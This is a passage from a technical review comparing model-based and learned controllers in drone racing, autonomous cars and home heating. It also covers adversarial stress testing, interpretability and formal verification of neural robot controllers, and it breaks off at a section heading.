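where p is the drone's position, p₀ a corner of the tunnel's cross-section, n a unit vector pointing across the tunnel, and W half its width. The controller can choose any route inside, including a short cut close to the corner of a gate.

Every plan must also end on a precomputed closed circuit through the gate centres, which the drone could repeat indefinitely. The circuit serves as the terminal region used in stability proofs for MPC, because it gives every plan a safe continuation. Krinner and colleagues prove that if the model is exact and the optimisation has a solution at the start, it has a solution at every later step and the drone never leaves the tunnel.

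The real flights fall outside this guarantee, because the researchers replaced the tunnel's hard walls with a steep penalty:

penalty = log(1 + e^(−100h))

Here h is the distance inside the wall in metres. The penalty is 0.007 at five centimetres inside, 0.69 at the wall and 5.0 at five centimetres outside. With hard walls, a small error in the model or the position estimate could put the drone just outside the tunnel, where the optimisation problem might have no solution. The solver also had time for only one iteration before each command, which made hard walls numerically fragile.

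The controller had two further improvements. Krinner and colleagues fitted simple formulas for the aerodynamic forces to recorded flights, and they used a search program to tune eight settings for the shortest lap time over as many as 600 simulated runs. Earlier model-driven baselines had often lacked such tuning. These are the results on the real drone:

| Controller | Average lap | Success rate |
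|---|---|---|
| Older contouring control, tuned by the search program | 5.67 s | 59.3% |
| With tunnel | 5.41 s | 100% |
| With tunnel and fitted aerodynamics | 5.38 s | 100% |
| Trained policy | 5.35 s | 85% |

The policy's figures are identical to those Song and colleagues had published. The best model-driven controller and the policy differ by 0.03 seconds, much less than the variation from lap to lap.

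Most of the gain in reliability seems to come from the tunnel. The older controller still failed in about 40% of its attempts after being tuned by the same search program, while the tunnel version succeeded every time, even without the fitted aerodynamics. This supports Song's view that the objective matters more than the optimiser, since Krinner and colleagues kept MPC and changed its objective. It also counts against the view that splitting the task into planning and control inevitably limits model-driven controllers. MPCC++ still needs a path, but mainly to locate the tunnel and measure progress.

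The perfect record comes from ten flights of three laps each. Even if the laps were independent, 30 successes in 30 would be consistent with a true failure rate of almost 10%, at 95% confidence. The policy's 85% could be 17 successes in 20, and with counts that small, the difference in reliability could be due to chance.

MPCC++ required much more engineering than the policy. The team had to compensate for delays, handle optimisation problems that had no solution, and convert the planned rotor thrusts into commands that the drone's flight computer accepts. The optimisation ran on a separate computer that sent commands by radio, whereas the policy needs only a quick pass through a small network. But the tunnel in MPCC++ gives engineers a setting that a policy trained on gate progress lacks. They can start with a narrow tunnel, watch the drone fly safely, and then widen the tunnel for speed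 without retuning anything.

### Why top speeds mislead

Song and colleagues report a peak speed of 108 kilometres per hour, and Krinner and colleagues report more than 80. These speeds are weak evidence about the controllers because the drones were different. Song and colleagues reached 108 with a specially built drone whose motors could lift twelve times its weight. For their comparison with MPC, they used a less powerful drone, the same type that Krinner and colleagues used. With that type of drone on the same track, the average lap times were within 1% of each other.

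The trained policy flew the powerful drone close to its limits. It completed all 15 laps, at times with full throttle and accelerations above 12 g. On one flight, the voltage of an old battery dropped sharply, and the policy flew more slowly but still finished.

A drone's top speed depends on the track layout as much as on its motors, because long straights raise it and tight turns lower it. Even on the same track, lap times are comparable only if the drones, sensors and timing rules are the same.

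### Tracks absent from training

A racing policy usually trains on the track where it will race, so its lap times don't show whether it can race on other tracks. *Environment as Policy* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2024) reports that racing policies fail on unseen layouts and need complete retraining. Song and colleagues could train a policy in minutes, so training a new one for every track was not much of a burden.

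Wang and colleagues found that training on many random tracks, the obvious remedy, can overburden the policy, which then learns to fly poorly. They trained a second policy to design tracks that were difficult but achievable for the racing policy at its current level. A single racing policy trained this way flew complex tracks it had not trained on, both in simulation and on a real drone. The approach resembles the search for high-regret levels that reduced goal misgeneralization in mazes.

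Adapting a model-driven controller to a new track means changing the gate positions in its equations. MPCC++ requires the order and exact positions of the gates, from which it can construct a new tunnel without training. However, Krinner and colleagues flew only the Split-S track and fitted their aerodynamic formulas to flights on it, so they did not establish how well the controller would perform on other tracks.

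### The drone races of 2025 and 2026

Song and colleagues also raced their policy against three professional pilots in June 2022, and the policy set the fastest lap times. The arena's cameras gave the policy nearly perfect position measurements, with less delay than the pilots experienced, but later competitions removed that advantage.

In April 2025 the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) gave every team the same drone, with a single forward-facing camera and motion sensors, and banned external tracking. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, from Delft University of Technology. One network finds the gates in the camera image, and a conventional filter combines their positions with a model of the drone to estimate the drone's state. A small policy with three layers of 64 units then sets the motor commands 500 times a second, with no conventional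 control loop beneath it. The drone reached 100 kilometres per hour.

The drone won the time trial, with a best time of 16.56 seconds for two laps through 11 gates, and then beat three human world champions in a knockout. The official results list no finishing times for the champions in those heats, or for either side in the final, so the knockout is better evidence of who stayed in the air than of who was faster. The drone was also faster, finishing its semi-final in 16.59 seconds, while the quickest human time in the published results was 19.14.

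The Delft team trained several policies for the event, from aggressive to cautious. The fastest took about 16 seconds. The most reliable took about 23 seconds and succeeded in 88.4% of 43 flights, and the team attributes most of that policy's failures to hardware or development problems. Before flying, the researchers ran each policy 100 times in a simulator that varied every physical parameter by 30%. The average simulated times closely matched the real ones, but the simulations predicted crash rates much less accurately because they did not accurately reproduce the vision system's errors.

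During the fastest lap, the measured forces sometimes went outside the 30% range, and the policy still finished. Bahnam and colleagues take this as evidence for randomizing heavily in training. But this was one lap, and it does not show how far outside the range the policy would keep working.

Another team at the same event used separate planning and control modules. Its drone reached 43.2 kilometres per hour in the time trial, according to *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025). The drones were identical, which makes this a fairer comparison than most, but the teams' vision systems also differed, and a drone with an uncertain position estimate has to fly slowly whatever controller it uses.

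In the next season's final, in January 2026, the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim beat an autonomous drone from TII Racing in a best-of-nine match, as Dajani (2026) reports in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*. Each had won four races when the drone struck a gate in the last one, according to Fast Company Middle East. Such a collision can come from a wrong position estimate as easily as from a wrong command. TII Racing had also set the fastest autonomous lap of the championship, 12.032 seconds, according to tbreak's *Man vs Machine*. That time isn't comparable with Delft's 16.56 seconds, which covered two laps at an earlier event.

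*Science Robotics* published the Delft work in October 2026, as 张 (2026) reported in *荷兰一款AI控制无人机时速达百公里*. Another contest, the AI Grand Prix, planned an indoor final in Ohio for November 2026. Races like these test complete systems, so they show what a trained policy can achieve but not how much the controller contributed to the result.

### Full-size racing cars

The evidence from car racing, by contrast, favors model-based controllers. A2RL held its first car race in April 2024 on the Formula 1 circuit in Abu Dhabi, with eight teams and identical 550-horsepower cars. The winning team, from the Technical University of Munich, controlled its car almost entirely with models. Hoffmann, Sagmeister and colleagues (2026) describe the software in *Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge*.

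Before the race, an optimisation program computed the fastest line around the track. During the race, a planner generated many candidate paths for the next four seconds, discarded those that left the track or required too much grip, and chose the remaining path with the best score. A robust form of MPC converted this path into target accelerations and kept the car within a tube around the path despite errors in the model and the state estimate. Conventional feedback loops then controlled the steering, throttle and brakes. The main learned component was a neural network that detected other cars in the laser scans, and the team ran a conventional detection method alongside it.

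Much of the car's speed came from better descriptions of its limits. The available grip can vary by 50% around a racetrack, so the team divided the track into cells and gave each one a multiplier θ:

greatest permitted acceleration = θ × greatest acceleration in the vehicle model

After each run, the engineers could raise θ, the grip value, in one corner without changing the others. Traction control and anti-lock brakes were a backup if they raised it too far. They had the car for two months, and every crash would have taken away track time and strained other parts. A reward-trained policy has no separate number for the grip in turn 6, so an engineer who wanted more speed there would have to retrain it and check the rest of the lap again.

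The team also changed how the controller represented the limit on combined braking and cornering. Suppose the tyres can deliver 20 metres per second squared in any direction. A car braking at 10 can then corner at up to 17.3. The earlier controller's diamond-shaped limit would allow only 10, while the new octagonal limit, drawn inside the true one, would allow 15.9. Hoffmann and colleagues say that this change improved their lap time significantly.

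Every session started on cold tyres. The team measured how grip changed with temperature and built this into the planner, which let its car go faster than its rivals in the opening laps of the final. The car started third and won. Its best qualifying lap, 118.985 seconds, was within 10% of the professional driver Daniil Kvyat's time.

In an earlier event, the car had hit an opponent while trying to overtake. The engineers traced the crash to their software's assumption that the opponent would head for the inside of the corner, when in fact the opponent braked early. The software predicted only one path for each opponent, and the engineers concluded that a single prediction cannot represent the range of things an opponent might do. They could diagnose the crash because the software produced the prediction as a separate quantity and recorded it.

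Hoffmann and colleagues say that the grip map required significant manual work, and that their models, which assume steady cornering, will need to include rapid changes before the car can get much faster. Their victory shows that a model-driven car can win, but they did not compare their software with reinforcement learning, so we can't tell whether a trained car would have lost. Maher (2026) reports in *AI is getting frighteningly close to matching F1 drivers around a circuit* that by September 2026 autonomous cars were only a few seconds a lap slower than human drivers.

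*Race to Recovery* (2026) calls reinforcement learning the strongest demonstrated approach to control at the limit of handling. It cites superhuman lap times in the driving simulator Gran Turismo and the racing drone Swift, which beat champion pilots in 2022. Neither involved a physical car. In *Drive Fast, Learn Faster* (2025), Hildisch, Ghignone and colleagues write that on real vehicles, controllers trained by reinforcement learning had been consistently slower than the best classical ones. They suspect that the gap between simulation and reality is especially hard to close for racing cars.

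They avoided the gap by training on the real car, a one-tenth-scale model. After 20 minutes of driving, a policy that adjusted a conventional controller's commands had lap times up to 11.5% shorter than the best classical method's. A policy that drove alone needed three times as much training and was slightly slower, but it also beat the previous best. During training the car repeatedly left the track and a conventional controller steered it back each time, which is acceptable with a small model car but not with a 550-horsepower one.

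### Heating a house

*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on a much slower machine, the heat pump of an occupied 1920s house in Indiana. Each controller chose the thermostat setting once an hour, planning 24 hours ahead. The trial covered heating only. Earlier published field tests of reinforcement learning in homes totaled 43 days.

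Both controllers used the same equation for the indoor temperature T:

C × rate of change of T = (Tₘ − T)/Rₘ + (Tₒᵤₜ − T)/Rₒᵤₜ + heating + other heat

C is the heat needed to warm the house by one degree. Tₘ is the temperature of its walls and furnishings, and Tₒᵤₜ is the outdoor temperature. Rₘ and Rₒᵤₜ are the resistances to heat flow from each. For MPC, engineers fitted the model's parameters to past data in several stages and then fixed them. The learning controller, Ibex-RL, started by imitating the old thermostat schedule. It then updated the parameters every night, along with the weights in its cost function, to predict the temperature better and earn more reward. Unlike the racing policies, Ibex-RL also planned with a physical model, so the trial mainly compared engineering by hand with automatic adjustment.

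The MPC data came from February and March 2023, and Ibex-RL ran in January and February 2025. After removing days with faults or missing data, the researchers had 23 days of data for each controller, plus 65 days with the ordinary thermostat. They adjusted the energy figures for the weather.

| Measure | Ordinary thermostat | MPC | Ibex-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy saved | – | 18.1% | 20.9% |
| Energy saved, adjusted for indoor temperature | – | 11.3% | 8.0% |
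| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Predicted share of people dissatisfied | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |

Ibex-RL saved slightly more energy partly because it kept the house colder. Once the researchers removed that effect, MPC was slightly ahead, but neither difference between the controllers was statistically significant. The 95% confidence intervals for the savings in the first row are 4% to 31% for MPC and 3% to 38% for Ibex-RL.

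The occupants reported discomfort three times under Ibex-RL, once on its second day and twice in the middle of the month. On the later occasions the house was at 18 °C, the temperature they had said they preferred for that hour. The house may have been colder because of how the controllers weighted discomfort rather than because of a weakness of learning. MPC recalculated its weight every 12 hours, aiming to keep predicted dissatisfaction below 10%, whereas the reward for Ibex-RL used a fixed weight that the researchers had chosen from simulations.

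Ibex-RL learned a partly wrong model. Its estimate of the effect of sunlight drifted below zero, as if sunshine cooled the house, and its penalty for using the heat pump fell to zero, which the researchers could not explain. Even at the start, its model was far from the one fitted for MPC. With 20 °C indoors, −10 °C outdoors and no sun or other heat, the MPC model implies that an unheated house would at first cool by 2.2 °C an hour, while the Ibex-RL model implies 4.6 °C an hour. Ibex-RL still saved energy, so a controller can work well with a poor model. Because each learned number stood for something physical, the researchers could see that the one for sunlight was impossible. They could not have spotted such an error by looking at a weight in an ordinary network.

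Several faults came from the equipment around the controllers. Both controllers could only request a temperature, not set the heat pump's power, and the thermostat's sensor was in a different place from the one they used, so the pump often stopped earlier than planned. Communication and measurement failures interrupted Ibex-RL five times, for a total of about seven days. A lost command leaves MPC without control for about an hour. It can also corrupt a learning controller, which may record a command that the heat pump never received and learn from the result. Mulayim and colleagues recommend checking that the thermostat has changed before using the data.

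The researchers' first MPC deployment took about 190 days of a doctoral student's work, including 150 on sensors, databases and other groundwork. Ibex-RL took 45 days but reused that groundwork. For another house, the researchers estimate nine engineer-days for MPC and six for Ibex-RL, including four days in each case for installing sensors and connecting the thermostat. At more than $1,000 a day, even one day of an engineer's time would cost as much as a typical home saves in several years with either controller.

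## Searching for failures and explanations in trained controllers

Races and field trials test a controller only in the conditions that happen to arise. A walking robot may cross rough ground for months without encountering the brief combination of wrong measurements and badly timed pushes that would make it fall. Researchers search for such weaknesses in advance by training a second policy to make the robot fall. They also try to work out how the controller's neural network produces its commands, either by examining its internal activity or by replacing it with something simpler.

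### Why random tests miss weak points

In the one-variable example, the flat law gives 1.2x between −1 and 1 and stays at its limit outside that range. A single push that adds 0.8 to x from rest does no harm, because x falls to 0.24 at the next step. But if the push repeats at every step, x goes from 0.8 to 1.04, 1.16, 1.34, 1.61, 2.02 and 2.62. Once x has passed 2.4, the plant cannot recover even if the pushes stop. Under the rule u = 1.2x, the same pushes never move x beyond 0.8/(1 − 0.3), or 1.14.

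A tester who draws pushes at random between −0.8 and 0.8 will rarely produce such a run, since one push the other way undoes most of the progress. More dimensions make the odds worse. If a fall takes ten successive pushes, each in the right one of four directions, ten random pushes have less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing it. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) attributes the difficulty of making driverless cars safe to this combination of rare dangerous events and a space of many dimensions.

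The timing of a push can also determine whether a trained controller recovers. In *Neural dynamics of robust legged robots*, Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2024) pushed simulated four-legged robots sideways for 80 milliseconds. The most robust policy recovered in 98% of trials when the push came at the start of the stride, but in 5% when it came 200 milliseconds later. Pushing at random times would expose this weakness quickly, but a tester who always pushed at the start of the stride would miss it.

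Engineers can use reinforcement learning to search for a controller's failures in simulation. Ritchie Lee described this method in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) and applied it to a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions. A learning agent controls the disturbances in the simulator. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the agent's reward depends on whether a failure occurs and how likely the disturbances were, so the agent looks for the most probable path to a failure. The method doesn't need access to the controller's internals. One variant looks for situations in which one system fails and another does not, which would suit a comparison between a model-driven controller and a trained one.

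Other kinds of guided search also find more failures than random testing does. For two driving systems, *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) reports a failure rate 129% higher than with random testing.

### An adversary for a walking robot

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, trained adversaries against controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. At each step the adversary observes the robot and chooses a disturbance within set limits. Its reward is

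−1 while the robot has not failed + bonuses for tilting, shaking and excessive joint torque

The bonuses guide the search before it has caused any falls. The researchers first tried rewarding the adversary with the negative of the robot's own reward. That adversary made the robot follow its speed commands badly but never made it fall, because most of the robot's reward concerned things other than staying upright.

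Without further restriction, the adversary tends to switch between its most extreme disturbances at every step, which real sensor errors rarely do. Shi and colleagues therefore penalized large weights in the adversary's network, which makes its output change smoothly as the robot moves.

Their first target was a simple policy that walked on flat ground at 0.4 metres per second without seeing the terrain. The adversary could push the body with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis, about a fifth of the weight of a 50-kilogram robot. For comparison, the researchers ran four standard push tests within the same limits: a constant push, random pushes that changed every two seconds, maximum-strength pushes whose direction changed randomly every two seconds, and a single shove lasting 0.2 seconds. The learned adversary caused a fall every time, whereas none of the standard tests caused a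 fall in 1,000 trials.

People did little better than the standard tests. The researchers gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to bring down the simulated robot, using joysticks that controlled the pushes and some of the speed commands. Three succeeded, after 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds of attack. To make the comparison fair, the researchers trained an adversary that could not see the joint readings and could change its output only five times a second, and it brought the robot down in 1.38 seconds.

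A policy trained with domain randomization, using random forces of up to 100 newtons, withstood stronger attacks than one trained without it, but an adversary with the same 100-newton limit still made it fall. Training the policy further against the adversary again increased the force needed to make it fall.

### The weakness in a field-proven controller

The second target was a far more capable policy that used terrain measurements and had a memory. It had controlled a robot for the team that won the Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA. It rarely failed in the field.

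Shi and colleagues used their experience of field robotics to limit the adversary's disturbances. The adversary could add an error of up to 3 degrees to the robot's estimate of its orientation, change its speed commands by up to 0.5 metres per second, and push its feet with up to 15 newtons. No disturbance could change by more than a tenth of its maximum in each fiftieth of a second. The 3-degree limit was realistic, since the robot's real estimator had been wrong by almost that much on a flat indoor floor.

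The adversary destabilised the robot on flat ground using only false orientations and bad commands, first in simulation and then on the real machine. The researchers stopped the real test just before the fall to protect the hardware. When they limited the orientation error to 2 degrees, the robot stayed up in both settings.

The adversary could not bring the robot down using only false orientations, only bad commands or only pushes, but any two of these together were enough. Tests that vary one thing at a time would have missed this weakness. In simulation, the adversary also made use of nearby stairs, first turning the robot towards the edge and then making it fall.

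The team then trained the policy further, with the adversary supplying the disturbances 5% of the time. After this, new adversaries could not make the robot fall in simulation or in the real world, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The extra training had little effect on ordinary walking. Across four kinds of terrain, the average error in following speed commands changed by between −0.006 and +0.008 metres per second.

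So the controller had worked in the field without revealing the weakness, and a small amount of further training removed at least the part that the adversary had found. It is harder to say how often the weakness would make the robot fall in ordinary use. The adversary's disturbances were limited in size and speed, but its reward did not account for how likely they were, unlike the reward in adaptive stress testing. Orientation errors of 3 degrees occur, but errors that rise and fall at exactly the wrong moments, together with matching bad commands, may be very rare.

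Shi and colleagues also briefly attacked a model-driven controller, using the same limits and reward against MPC on a smaller robot, the Unitree A1, in simulation. The attacks succeeded, so planning with a physical model does not by itself protect a robot from false measurements. But they gave no success rates and the robots differed, so the result doesn't show which kind of controller is harder to bring down.

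A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety, and ruling out failure over a whole range of disturbances requires a proof. In one experiment, the researchers allowed the adversary to push the simple robot from one side only, then trained the policy to withstand those pushes. A new adversary without this restriction quickly exposed the robot's remaining vulnerability to pushes from the other side. Each run also tends to find only one kind of attack. Shi and colleagues found different failures, such as a leg hitting the body or a knee motor exceeding its torque limit, by changing the adversary's reward, but they acknowledge that they cannot guarantee they found every weakness.

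### Humanoids

A humanoid has a smaller base than a four-legged robot and falls further. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, extended the method to the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. Their adversary could falsify the robot's readings and its map of the ground, alter its commands, and weaken or strengthen its joints. It was penalized each time it interfered, so it learned to attack selectively. It did not attack on flat ground, but as the robot began to climb stairs, a brief attack was enough to make it fall.

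The researchers compared policies trained with no disturbances, with random ones, and against the adversary. These were their success rates in simulation:

| Training | Random disturbances in the test | Learned adversary in the test |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | 77.3% | 0% |
| Random disturbances | 94.4% | 0% |
| Learned adversary | 97.4% | 95.7% |

The random and learned disturbances had the same limits. An engineer who saw only the first column might think the second policy nearly as good as the third. The 95.7% figure calls for some caution, though, because that policy had been trained against the same kind of adversary.

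Training against the adversary also helped on the real robot. In 20 attempts on each of five surfaces, the policy trained with random disturbances succeeded in 64 of 100 attempts, and the policy trained against the adversary succeeded in 90. The largest gain was on stairs, where the success rate rose from 45% to 85%. These results are better evidence than the simulated scores because nobody designed the stairs or the gravel to resemble the adversary's attacks.

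Training against an adversary can also make a policy too cautious. When Zhang, Cao and colleagues let the adversary interfere at every step, the policy did worse in calm conditions than the one trained with random disturbances. Limiting the adversary to a few attacks at vulnerable moments reduced this drop in performance. H-infinity control has the same trade-off.

Other work on two-legged robots found similar but smaller effects. *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025) reports that adversarial training raised the average time before a fall from 8.48 to 9.71 seconds in tests with constant pushes of up to 30 newtons. Each test ended at ten seconds, so the average could not have risen much further.

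*SafeFall* (2025) supports the finding that combined disturbances are the most dangerous. It identified six main causes of falls in tests of a real humanoid and found that they rarely occurred alone. A sensor might drift while something pushed the robot, or a foot might slip during a control delay. *SafeFall* therefore combined one to three causes in each of 81,920 simulated runs. It used these runs to train one network to predict falls and another to soften them.

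Researchers still use fixed push tests. *ADP* (2026), a study of humanoid walking, measures robustness by suddenly changing the robot's velocity in one of four directions. This kind of test helps find how hard a single shove the robot can take, but it provides little information about how the robot handles a series of weak disturbances of several kinds, which made the field-proven ANYmal fall.

### Reading physical quantities from a network

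An adversary can show that a robot falls without showing why. If the network encodes something physical, such as the slope of the ground, an engineer might be able to read that value from the network and see what has gone wrong. Ha and colleagues point out that walking policies estimate the state implicitly, so it is plausible that these policies encode such values.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SleepWalking*, trained a simulated humanoid to climb stairs without any sight of the terrain. They then fitted *linear probes*, which estimate a physical quantity from a weighted sum of the activity in one layer of the network. They scored each probe, on data it had not seen, by

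R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors)/(sum of squared deviations from the average)

An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. At 0.75, the typical error is half what that guess would give. The probes in this table read the last layer before the commands:

| Quantity | R² for the true value | R² for the network's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity of the body | 0.76 | 0.88 |
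| Joint speeds | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Slope of the ground ahead | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Heights of the surrounding ground | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The network's own estimate comes from an extra output that Pan and colleagues attached during training and removed afterwards. They trained the network to reconstruct these quantities through that output, which is partly why the network contains this information. A policy trained on reward alone might retain less of it. The second column is higher because the network has to infer the terrain from sensors in the robot's legs alone, and its estimate may be wrong.

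The slope estimate shows how it goes wrong. When a foot first struck a stair, the true slope was about 0.3 radians (17 degrees), but the estimate was 0.175. Less than half a second later it had overshot to more than 0.5, and it approached the true value only after about a second. An engineer could turn this into a test by placing a second obstacle where the robot would reach it before the estimate settles.

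Pan and colleagues also used the extra output to predict the robot's next readings, fed these back into the policy in place of real ones, and repeated this for one second. During steady climbing, the imagined robot kept climbing. Just after the first collision with a stair, it ended in a badly unstable pose. According to the researchers, this pose is not a forecast of a fall, because prediction errors accumulate and take the network into conditions absent from its training.

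Another limitation of probes is that they show only that information is present, and the policy may not use it. Some patterns are also to be expected. *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (2026) reports that a policy for Half-Cheetah, the simulated runner, contains a repeating series of phases that people can interpret. But Rush and colleagues had already remarked about a similar earlier finding that cycles in a walking network are unsurprising because walking is a cycle.

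### Switching parts of the network off

Researchers can find out what a network uses by disabling part of it and watching the robot. Rush and colleagues did this with their most robust policy. In simulation, that policy always recovered from a sideways push of 3.5 times the robot's weight if the push came at the start of the stride. It recovered by swinging a hind leg far out to the side.

They used the network's gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributed to that movement, and chose four of the 128 neurons that carry the output of its memory. Holding those four at their average values cut recovery from 100% to 42%. The gradients were less helpful for the neurons that store the memory, so the researchers disabled these in thousands of random combinations and recorded which ones were disabled when the robot fell. Disabling the seven most strongly associated with falls cut recovery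 to 3%.

The same method works on the sensors. Without its reading of sideways speed, the robot slid further sideways as it walked and never recovered from the push. Without its reading of how fast its body was rolling, it walked with no visible change but recovered only 12% of the time, so a test of normal walking would not have revealed the fault. With the whole memory disabled, the robot could still walk, but at 1.6 metres per second instead of 2.

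These experiments predicted a limited kind of failure. The gradients identified neurons whose loss would harm recovery, and the researchers confirmed this. An engineer could also use the sensor results to decide which readings need a backup. But neither result shows which pushes would topple an undamaged robot. Rush and colleagues found the weak point in the middle of the stride by pushing the robot at different times, not by studying its neurons.

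*Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) noted that researchers had done relatively little of this work on robots. They have since done more, much of it on large networks that use camera images and written instructions to move a robot arm. These networks learn mainly from demonstrations, so they provide only indirect evidence about controllers trained on reward.

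In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) separated the activity of three such networks into *features*, patterns of which only a few are active at once. They named a feature, for example "gripper closing next", only if the name was right at least 90% of the time on new runs. When they forced a named feature on in OpenVLA, one of the networks, the arm usually moved as the name implied. In another, π0.5, the arm moved the opposite way. The name still identified something the network used, but an engineer would have predicted the wrong movement from it.

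An alarm based on these features caught 99% of π0.5's failures in simulation, with false alarms in 3% of successful runs. An alarm based on all the activity in the same layers caught 95%, with twice as many false alarms. But the better alarm typically sounded ten steps after the failure had begun, so it mostly detected failures rather than predicting them. A language model that turned the active features into a written diagnosis identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases for OpenVLA, about as often as a simple mechanical rule.

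### Replacing the network with something readable

If a network is too complicated to understand, an engineer can try to copy its behaviour into a simpler form, which is called *distillation*. The copy may be less accurate, and like other policies learned from demonstrations, it can fail when its own errors lead it into situations the demonstrations didn't cover.

Acero and Li (2024), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Policies for Interpretable Robot Locomotion*, dealt with this by letting the copy control a simulated four-legged robot for a growing share of the steps while they recorded what the network would have done in each state. Training the networks had taken 205 hours of simulated time for each gait, and copying them took ten minutes. They made three kinds of copy for each of the four gaits, which were walking, trotting, pacing and bounding. The first kind was a sum of many small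 decision trees, the second was a sum of lookup tables that each depended on one or two inputs, and the third was a formula of limited length built from operations such as addition, multiplication and sines.

| Copy | R² against the network's commands | Result when controlling the robot alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of decision trees | 0.95 to 0.99 | Stable in all gaits, with 2% to over 10% more reward than the network |
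| Sum of lookup tables | 0.96 to 0.99 | Stable in all gaits, with reward generally maintained or slightly higher |
| Formula | 0.66 to 0.73 | No more than a couple of strides |

The formulas lost the most performance, although they would have helped an engineer most, because a formula could in principle support the kind of calculation that gives LQR its margins. These formulas reproduced the commands too roughly to keep the robot walking, though Acero and Li point out that a longer search might have found better ones. The trees and tables performed well and showed which inputs mattered, most often the joint's own previous command. That describes the controller in ordinary walking, but it doesn't identify the conditions in which the robot will fall.

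A decision tree is easy to read only if it is small. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) reports that, for one set of policies controlling several communicating agents, the trees had about 1,800 decision points per agent when each decision was limited to 15 questions, and about 4,200 when the limit was 20. An engineer can trace the questions that led to one command, which helps after an accident, but nobody could predict the controller's behavior by reading the whole tree.

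Much smaller trees can be enough for slower machines with simpler choices. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) describes decision-tree copies of a trained heat-pump controller, with 3 to 31 decision points each. On 14 days of data held out from training, the larger trees earned nearly as much reward as the original. A heating engineer could check every branch of such a tree by hand, including branches for weather that did not occur in those 14 days.

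The clearest example of using a formula to look for failures starts from a model of a system, not a controller. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) trained a network to imitate how a system changes over time, distilled it into a formula, and gave the formula to an optimisation program that searched for inputs leading to failure. The formula added some error but stayed accurate in the regions that mattered for the search. The best formula was shorter and followed whole trajectories better than the one that most closely fitted the system's momentary rate of change. A close match from step to step is therefore a poor guide to whether a copy will fail where the original does.

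## Proofs and run-time guards for neural controllers

Since about 2019, researchers have written programs that can prove that a neural controller stabilises the plant from every state in a region, which an adversary's search cannot prove. So far these proofs exist only for plants with few state variables. For plants with more, engineers can leave the network unproved and add a *run-time guard*, a separate component that checks each command and overrides any that would break a safety condition.

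### How a program proves stability

Like the stability proofs for MPC, the proof needs a Lyapunov function, which is an energy-like quantity. If this function falls at every step throughout a region that the plant cannot leave, the plant reaches the target from anywhere in that region. Control engineers call such a region a *region of attraction*.

Unlike LQR, a neural controller does not come with a Lyapunov function, so researchers usually train a second network to act as one. Training samples only some of the states, so a program must then check the rest.

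The flat law from the one-variable example is small enough to check by hand. A network with two ReLU units computes it exactly:

u = 1.2 × ReLU(x + 1) − 1.2 × ReLU(x − 1) − 1.2

Take |x|, the size of the deviation, as the Lyapunov function. The program has to show that every step brings x closer to zero.

The crudest method bounds each quantity separately. When x is between 1 and 2, the network's output is 1.2, so the next state is between 0.3 and 1.8. These bounds don't rule out a rise from 1 to 1.8. Only x = 2 leads to 1.8, so no such rise can happen, but the separate bounds don't record which x leads to which next state. The program therefore splits the range and checks each piece. Between 1 and 1.25, the next state is at most 0.675, which is below 1, so this piece passes. After a few more splits, the whole range passes in five pieces. A piece that starts at x = a must be narrower than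 0.8 − a/3, so the pieces have to shrink as they approach 2.4, and none can reach it. Beyond 2.4, the program finds a counterexample, such as 2.5, which leads to 2.55.

Better bounds keep track of how each quantity depends on x. The change in x over one step is 0.5x − 1.2, which is at most −0.2 for x between 1 and 2, so the whole range passes in a single check. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how a widely used verification program does this for whole networks. The program encloses each bent or curved operation between two straight lines, then carries these lines through the controller, the plant's equations and the Lyapunov function to get a guaranteed limit on the result. If the limit is inconclusive, the program splits the region and repeats the calculation on the pieces, processing tens of thousands at once on a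 graphics processor. It reports the property as verified, false or unknown.

A Lyapunov function is hardest to check near the target, where its value is close to zero and barely decreases. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) therefore sets the verification program to favour cuts through the target. Many proofs leave out a small neighbourhood around the target.

Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hyperlyve* that this kind of check is co-NP-complete for Lyapunov functions computed by ReLU networks. A single state that violates the Lyapunov conditions refutes a candidate function, and the violation is quick to confirm. But every known method of showing that no such state exists takes exponential time in the worst case.

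Researchers can train a network to be easier to check. The usual method searches for counterexamples, adds them to the training data and repeats, but this doesn't encourage tight bounds. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) trained on the bounds themselves and split difficult pieces of the state space during training. For a drone with six state variables, they started with 46,336 pieces and ended with 29 million, of which 95.6% needed no further splitting. The final proof started from these pieces and took 49 seconds. The previous best method took 1.1 hours to prove a region one-sixteenth the size.

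### The largest systems with proofs

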